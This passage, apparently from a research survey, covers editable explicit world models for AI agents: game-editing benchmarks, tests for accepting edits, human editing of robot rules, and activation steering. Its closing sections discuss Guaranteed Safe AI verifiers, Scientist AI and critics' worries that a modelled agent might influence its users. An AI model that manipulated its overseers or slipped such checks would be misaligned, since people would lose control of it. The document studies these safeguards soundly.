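| Depth | Example | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
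|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property: change an existing value or appearance | increase a weapon's damage | 96.3 | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| Entity: add content that follows existing rules | add a monster | 86.2 | 72.4 | 58.6 |
| Dynamics: change how things behave or interact | let players dash through the air | 81.5 | 66.7 | 44.4 |
| System: change several connected parts | add a tree of skills to unlock | 48.1 | 55.6 | 63.0 |

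GPT-5.6 Sol completed the most tasks overall, at 78.2%. On the 27 system-level edits, it met 88.8% of the individual requirements but completed only 13, because a task fails if any requirement is not met.

Deeper edits also have more requirements, with a median of 15 at the system level and 8 at the property level, which alone would make them harder to complete. But when Ku and colleagues compared tasks with similar numbers of requirements, property edits were still the most reliable, and dynamics and system edits generally did worse than shallower ones. Coupling between parts of the world therefore seems to make an edit riskier, beyond the effect of the number of requirements.

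The types of failure also changed with the depth of the edit. When property edits failed, the cause was almost always a wrong value or formula. At the system level, 43% of the behavioural failures involved new content that worked badly with existing parts of the game. This fits the results from g50t, where changing one mechanic could take very little work but new levels usually required changes across several types of object.

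Each agent attempted each task only once, so small differences between agents, such as GPT-5.6 Luna completing 17 system edits and Sol completing 13, could be chance. All the editors were machines and human programmers had written both games, so the study provides little evidence about human editors or learned models.

### Testing behaviour before accepting an edit

Ku and colleagues examined 320 failed runs. In 272 of them, the modified game built and loaded but behaved incorrectly. To catch such failures, their tests set up a situation in the game, trigger an action and measure the result.

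Agents see the requirements in English but not the tests, so they can't write code that merely satisfies the tests. In some Terraria tasks, for example, crafting should give each of two ingredients an independent 50% chance of being saved. The test checks that each of the four combinations occurs about a quarter of the time. A program that made one random choice for both ingredients would save each half the time but fail the test.

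Another 225 checks compare the modified game with the original to look for unwanted changes, and the agents passed between 96.9% and 100% of those they reached. But most of these checks are for property edits, so they largely don't test whether a new skill tree leaves the rest of the game intact.

Some systems apply similar tests to their own edits and keep the old version if the new one fails. *Mallea* (2026) describes one that tries a requested change on a copy of the world. In its example, a user adds magnetism to a world containing iron sheets and wooden blocks. The iron should now respond to a magnet, but every object should keep its position and any existing damage.

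A useful test of an edit must include cases the edit was not meant to fix. *PatchWorld* (2026) describes a looser form of the replay check. The system gives a language model up to 16 wrong predictions, has it repair the program, and accepts the repair only if predictions improve across a larger set of recorded steps.

*Kintsugi* (2026) applies the same principle to an agent's rules for household tasks. The agent had learned to carry an object to a container, but it failed when the container was closed. A rule to open every container would have helped in these cases, but the agent would have wasted steps and tried to open things that don't open. Under the accepted rule, the agent opens a container only if it is closed and the object has to go inside. The system commits a repair only if it improves the failing cases without making previously solved cases worse.

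A wrong rule can still pass a check against recorded cases. After the counter's first press at 2, both `x+2` and `x*2` pass the replay check. *Learning Explicit Behavioral Models with Adaptive Questions and World-Model Probes* (Shindo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) adds tests of actions the agent has not yet tried. Its models contain rules for choosing actions and separate rules, called mechanisms, for predicting what the actions will do. To probe the mechanisms, the system restores a saved moment in a game, takes a short series of actions, and compares the result with the model's prediction. For the counter, it could restore the number 5 and press the switch, because the two programs predict different results there. This method works only in worlds that can be saved and restored.

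The system also asks questions about the game, such as what causes the player to lose a life. An answer counts only if it is correct and something in the model supports it. Each proposed edit therefore has four measures: the game score, accuracy on questions, accuracy on recorded steps and accuracy on probes. If ΔV is the change in a measure, the system normally accepts an edit when

ΔV*ⱼ* ≥ τ*ⱼ* for at least one measure *j*, and ΔV*ₖ* ≥ −ρ*ₖ* for every measure *k*.

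Here τ is the smallest improvement that counts and ρ is the largest loss allowed. Suppose τ is 5 percentage points and ρ is 2 for every measure. An edit that raises the score by 10 points but lowers accuracy on probes by 6 fails. An edit that raises accuracy on probes by 6 points passes, even if the score and all other measures stay the same. The rule has exceptions, including one for edits that repair a confirmed error in a mechanism.

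In three Atari-style games, the models scored 0.61, 0.55 and 0.38 out of 1 for predicting changes in these probes. Decision trees trained on the same amount of data scored 0.21, 0.17 and 0.14. The researchers then changed one mechanic in each game and let the agents continue learning:

| Change | Explicit model: score at first → after adapting | Neural network: score at first → after adapting |
|---|---|---|
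| Faster monkeys | 71% → 94% | 54% → 66% |
| Oxygen runs out faster | 65% → 90% | 46% → 60% |
| Faster bombs | 61% → 86% | 38% → 53% |

The percentages are relative to each agent's score in the original game. With the same amount of additional play, the explicit models recovered more of their scores than a neural network trained by trial and error. The researchers also built a symbolic agent that selected its edits by score alone. It did worse in all three original games, but they did not report how it performed after the changes. The results therefore don't show whether the questions and probes made the models easier to adapt or whether explicit rules were enough.

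### Keeping the reasons beside the code

A program can pass all its tests without recording why it has a particular rule. In the game g50t, the agent first assumed that a certain kind of gate stayed open once someone had stepped on its plate. Later it found that a second step closed the gate. It changed the code and added a note naming the two presses responsible and explaining that the first idea had seemed right because nobody had stepped on a plate twice in the earlier levels.

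Courtis and colleagues tested the value of such notes on five games. One version of the agent kept notes on its observations, open questions and rejected explanations. A second kept only comments in the code, and a third had to delete even those. All three could use the full record of play.

| | Notes | Comments only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average game score (%) | 55.8 | 37.7 | 17.2 |
| Rounds of revision per level | 3.5 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
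| Tokens per level for revision (millions) | 5.7 | 9.2 | 12.3 |

The costs cover only levels that all three versions completed. Each version played each game once. The pattern did not hold in every game. In g50t, the agent scored the same with notes as with neither notes nor comments, and in another game the version with comments did best.

Notes may help an agent choose what to try as well as what to write. To separate these effects, the researchers also removed the notes in the g50t experiment, where every version received the same 757 actions. The programs written without notes predicted 66.9% of unseen steps correctly, compared with 83.9% for those written with notes. This suggests notes also help the language model interpret its evidence, though the results again varied widely between runs.

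Recording the reason for a rule is especially useful when the evidence turns out to be wrong. If the two presses on the plate had been a recording error, the note would show which rule depended on them. Shindo and colleagues store each rule's origin in their models, along with the episodes that support it and those in which it failed. Without such records, someone would have to work out the connection again from the whole history.

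An agent can also keep several possible corrections to its world model. *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* (2026) describes a learner that has to correct the condition under which an action works. It stores every correction that fits its observations, gives each a weight, and updates the weights as it acts. This set of corrections is a version space. The tests so far use small artificial tasks.

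### When people make the edits

Nobody appears to have published a controlled study of people editing a world model written by one of these code-writing agents. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) records people thinking aloud as they play ARC-AGI-3, but the players revise their own ideas about the games, not a program.

The closest evidence comes from robotics. Liang, Pellier and colleagues (2021), in *End-User Programming of Low- and High-Level Actions for Robotic Task Planning*, built a system called iRoPro in which users teach a robot by moving its arm. The robot notes which facts were true before and after the demonstration and derives a rule for the action:

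preconditions = facts that were true before but not after

effects = facts that were true after but not before.

If a user moves a block from A to B, the robot learns that the block must be on A before the move and will be on B after it. These rules are a small world model, which a planner uses to combine actions into longer tasks.

The robot's method misses any condition that stays true throughout the action. For example, a block must have nothing on top of it before the robot can pick it up from above, but this normally remains true afterwards, so the rule omits the condition. The user can add it from a plain-English menu, or leave it out when the robot grips from the side, so that the robot can move a whole pile. Liang, Pellier and colleagues explain in *iRoPro* (2021) that a wrong effect can cause trouble later because the planner may treat an occupied place as free.

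Twenty-one people with different levels of programming experience used the system for eight tasks. When a plan was wrong, they could open a summary of the robot's rules with hints about what to check, which helped them understand why the plan had failed. *A Framework for Robot Programming in Cobotic Environments* (2018) reports an earlier experiment in which people were also asked to improve an action's preconditions and effects after watching the robot fail.

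Liang and colleagues conclude that people can learn iRoPro easily whatever their background. Their study compared users whose robot suggested conditions with users whose robot didn't. Both groups could edit the rules, so the study does not show whether editing worked better than giving more demonstrations. The rules were also very small, with a fixed vocabulary of five properties and relations, whereas the world models for g50t had about a thousand lines of code.

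Users' opinions of an editing tool may not reliably indicate how well their edits work. In the study of soccer tactics described earlier, 18 of the 20 players told Kim and colleagues that the system was easy to correct. The players' corrections made the programs more complete, but the gain in correctness was not statistically significant.

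## Does an editable world model make a learner easier to steer?

Even a correct edit to a world model does not guarantee that an agent will behave differently. The case for steering an agent through its world model rests on four premises:

1. The agent uses the stored model to choose its actions.
2. A person can find the part of the model that needs to change.
3. Changing that part changes the agent's behaviour as the person expects.
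4. The change survives further learning.

If all four are true, editing the model steers the agent.

### Does the agent use its program?

In *VisualPatchWorld*, a planner chooses actions by running the program, so changing a constant affects the next plan. In Schema, a language model decides when to use the program, and it can also act on knowledge it never wrote down. Its training data probably describes many games in which spikes kill the player, so the agent may still avoid spikes after someone deletes the rule about them from the program.

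One solution is to let only the planner choose actions. Another is to check every action against the world model before the agent carries it out. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) assigns this check to a separate verifier, which works even if nobody understands the agent. Editing the world model then changes which actions pass the check, whatever else the agent's language model has learned. But the verifier can't make the agent propose the actions the editor wants, because it can only block actions.

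Editing a program does not steer a learner if researchers only fitted the program to the learner's behaviour afterwards. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, fitted such programs to wrong answers to ARC puzzles, in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule. For each wrong answer, they gave a language model the correct program and asked it to change up to eight lines. They ran the altered programs and kept those that reproduced the wrong answer, allowing up to two mismatched cells in larger grids.

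In one puzzle, every shape should turn blue except the least common one, which should turn red. The most common wrong answer matched a program that turns the rightmost shape red, a rule that fits the first two examples but not the third.

The method found programs that reproduced 49% of people's 7,402 wrong attempts and 51–63% of the wrong answers from two language models. But the people and models did not run these programs, so replacing "rightmost" with "least common" in the code would not change how they solve the next puzzle. A match also doesn't show that a person followed that rule, since at least half of the errors that the method could reproduce had two or more matching programs. The researchers also tested the method on 148 errors they had created by altering correct programs. With up to three changed lines, it found a matching program for 99% of them but recovered the exact alteration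 in only about two-thirds of cases.

A fitted program can still help someone steer a learner in other ways. For instance, a teacher who suspects that a student is using the "rightmost" rule can point to the third example.

### Finding the part to change

A world model may have thousands of lines, as PoE-World's did, and misleading function names, so a person who searches by name could edit the wrong function. But she doesn't have to read the whole model. When she notices a wrong prediction, a tool can list the rules that contributed to it, switch them off one at a time, and show how the prediction changes. This works even if the names are misleading, but it doesn't help her find a wrong rule that has not yet affected a prediction.

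Some knowledge may be too complicated to write as readable code. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a physicist who could program a rocket-steering algorithm she has discovered, but not the image processing she uses to recognise her mother.

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate. They suggest that a model could instead list everything a person might do, and the verifier could check every possibility. A model for a self-driving car might allow a pedestrian to stand still or step into the road, without predicting which. Such a model is easier to read and edit, but if it allows too many possibilities, the verifier may reject every useful action. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could build a model of human psychology that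 leaves nothing out.

### From a changed model to changed behaviour

An edit can have unexpected effects when parts of a model depend on one another, as the rules and fitted constants for PushT did. The best safeguard is to refit the constants and test the whole model before the agent uses it.

The agent's goal and planner also affect what it does. Suppose the counter shows 3, and an agent has to raise it as high as possible without going above a limit. The table shows its plan under different programs and limits:

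| Program | Limit | Planned presses | Predicted final number |
|---|---|---|---|
| `x+2` | 12 | 4 | 11 |
| `x*2` | 12 | 2 | 12 |
| `x*x` | 12 | 1 | 9 |
| `x*2` | 6 | 1 | 6 |

If the switch really doubles the number, correcting `x+2` to `x*2` gives the agent a better plan. Suppose a user wants the agent to press only once. She could replace the correct program with `x*x`, which predicts 9 after one press and 81 after two. The agent would press once and see 6 instead of 9, which refutes `x*x`. If it then went back to `x*2`, it would press again. Lowering the limit to 6 instead would stop the agent after one press and keep its model correct.

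A user should therefore edit the model when it is wrong about the world, and edit the goal when she wants a different outcome. WorldCoder makes this easier by keeping rewards in a separate function. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly separate the world model from the safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable.

The planner matters too, because an agent with a correct program can still plan badly, as one version of Schema did. Before accepting an edit, a user can have the agent plan with both the old and new models and compare the results. The comparison shows the combined effect of the model, goal and planner, but only in the situations she tries.

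### Keeping the edit

A learner that revises its model may overwrite a person's edit unless the system stores the edit as a constraint.

Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* describes plans for a database that would keep earlier versions of a world model, including abandoned ones, and could require a proof that each change respects the stored constraints. If two sets of changes conflicted, the database would identify the constraint they violated. Researchers do not seem to have tested how well people's edits to world models survive further learning.

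When new evidence refutes a correction stored in this way, the learner should tell the user and stop relying on the correction. But no reading can refute a limit such as "never go above 6", because it isn't a prediction. Only someone with the authority to change the goal should remove such a limit.

### Changing a neural network's plan

It is also possible to change an agent's plan without a program. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a neural network that had learned to play Sokoban by trial and error, without an explicit world model. They looked for a plan in its activations, the numbers it computes as it plays:

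1. They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read the agent's plans for each square of the board. One probe predicted whether the agent would step onto the square and from which direction. Another predicted whether it would push a box off the square and which way. Each could also answer "never".
2. Each probe learned a vector *w* of 32 numbers for every possible answer. Adding this vector to the activations *g* for a square pushes the network towards that answer: *g*′ = *g* + *w*.
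3. The researchers built levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long route.

They tested 200 levels of each type, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the longer route. The table gives success rates in percent for edits to each of the network's three layers, along with the results for random vectors of similar size:

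| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

A probe, like a program fitted to someone's answers, might describe a plan that the agent doesn't use. But editing this plan usually changes the agent's route, which shows that the plan affects behaviour.

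Finding the plan still took expert work. The researchers had to guess which concepts the network might represent, and they were helped by each square of the board having its own position in the network. The edits also did not last, since the researchers left the network's weights unchanged and added the "never" vectors again at every step.

If an agent plans with a program, a programmer could forbid the short route by adding a condition to the planner. The condition would be easier to read and would stay in place. Bush and colleagues did not compare the two approaches, but theirs has the advantage of working on an agent with no program to edit.

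### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some proposals for making advanced AI safe rely on explicit world models. Dalrymple and colleagues use the name Guaranteed Safe AI for approaches that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier proves that, according to the world model, a system meets the specification, or it calculates an upper bound on the probability that the system does not.

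One ranking orders world models by how much safety each kind could provide. Level 0 has no model, and level 1 is a black-box simulator. Level 3 consists of causal models that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 of models proved consistent with the laws of physics. Level 5 also has no model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. Programs written by language models could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people check them.

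The guarantee also has to allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system that the verifier has proved safe for *n* steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With an error rate of one in a thousand, this is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000.

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to complete sets of symbolic rules, and that software could rarely get accurate enough data about starting conditions. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that some proposals would require the equivalent of a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

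Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. They add that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and a model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans would show that accurate world models are possible. Even then, people might not be able to read or check such a model.

The main programme working on these ideas is Safeguarded AI, run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Ammann has succeeded Dalrymple as programme director. ARIA (2025) explained that general AI models had improved faster than expected, so the programme would invest in tools for them instead of building specialised AI systems. It moved £18 million into tools for mathematical modelling and verification.

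In the programme's May 2026 plan, Ammann considers it less likely that countries will soon agree to deploy powerful AI only behind such checks. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, which brings it closer to the verified software that Hatfield-Dodds supports. It is due to end in late 2027.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world without pursuing goals of its own. One part would generate theories, and another would use them to answer questions.

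*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea as a neural network that estimates the probability that statements in ordinary language are true. If an article calls a drug safe, the training data would record only that its author made this claim, and the network would have to estimate separately whether the drug is safe. This is meant to let the network learn from what people write without imitating their goals and mistakes. Training would never reward a prediction for its effects on the world, and a guardrail would withhold answers that the network estimated were too likely to cause harm.

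Their safety argument includes the bound

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, before training favours some over others. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply this share. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers are small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and nothing in the training rewards such coordination.

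People could inspect the statements behind an answer and ask how its probability would change under a different assumption. But they could not correct the network just by rewriting a statement, as they could with a program. A lasting correction would probably require new data and more training. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network may contain information it cannot put into words, so the statements might not reveal everything that affects an answer.

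*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that a system without goals could still give dangerous advice. Asked how to cure cancer, it might recommend building an agent to do so. The guardrail would check such answers, but the safety argument does not cover deliberate misuse or agents that people build with the predictor. The critic also argues that a system can't learn cause and effect unless it can act. The training data would include experimental results, which partly answers this objection, though the system could not run new experiments itself.

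A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* doubts that a powerful hypothesis generator would lack awareness of its own situation. The 2026 design does not depend on that lack of awareness. Its predictor may forecast the effects of its own answers, as long as training never rewards it for those effects.

In July 2026, Scientist AI was still mainly a theoretical design. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for turning ordinary text into suitable training data but do not provide a complete algorithm. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio directs research, mentions proposed experiments to test the assumptions and current work on extending the predictor to agents. According to Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, critics fear that the system will arrive too late to matter.

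### Standalone world models

In *Research Agenda* (2025), Thane Ruthenis proposes a readable world model that is not part of any agent. People would use it to find knowledge that could help make AI safe, such as a way to understand neural networks fully.

The method is to compress a large and varied dataset into the shortest possible description in a language that people can read, such as Python. Library learners use the same principle on a much smaller scale. Ruthenis expects the method to produce a hierarchy of concepts, each fairly simple to define in terms of earlier ones. A neural network would be a long description because each parameter would add to the length. The process that finds the model doesn't have to be readable.

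One commenter says this would require a revolution in program induction, the automatic learning of programs from data. Ruthenis answers that the agenda would draw on different mathematics instead of extending existing methods. Another commenter argues that a system could keep learning forever, even about wrinkled shirts, so it needs goals to decide what to study. Ruthenis replies that people could choose for it by selecting the data.

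A third objection is that an accurate model of the world would have to simulate agents, which might try to influence the people using it. Ruthenis suggests leaving agents out of the data, for example by modelling only physics and biology. The critic accepts that this is safer but points out that agents have influenced almost everything people observe. Ruthenis also agrees with critics that a powerful compression method could help someone build a dangerous agent, and plans to share details of such a method only with trusted people.

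No such world model exists yet. Ruthenis still lists the agenda as current work and is looking for funding, but the latest part of the series appeared in September 2025. At that time, the problem of dividing raw data into suitable datasets was almost untouched.

If the method worked, the model would ideally store each piece of information only once. A person could then correct a concept in one place, with the same benefits and risks as changing a shared library function.
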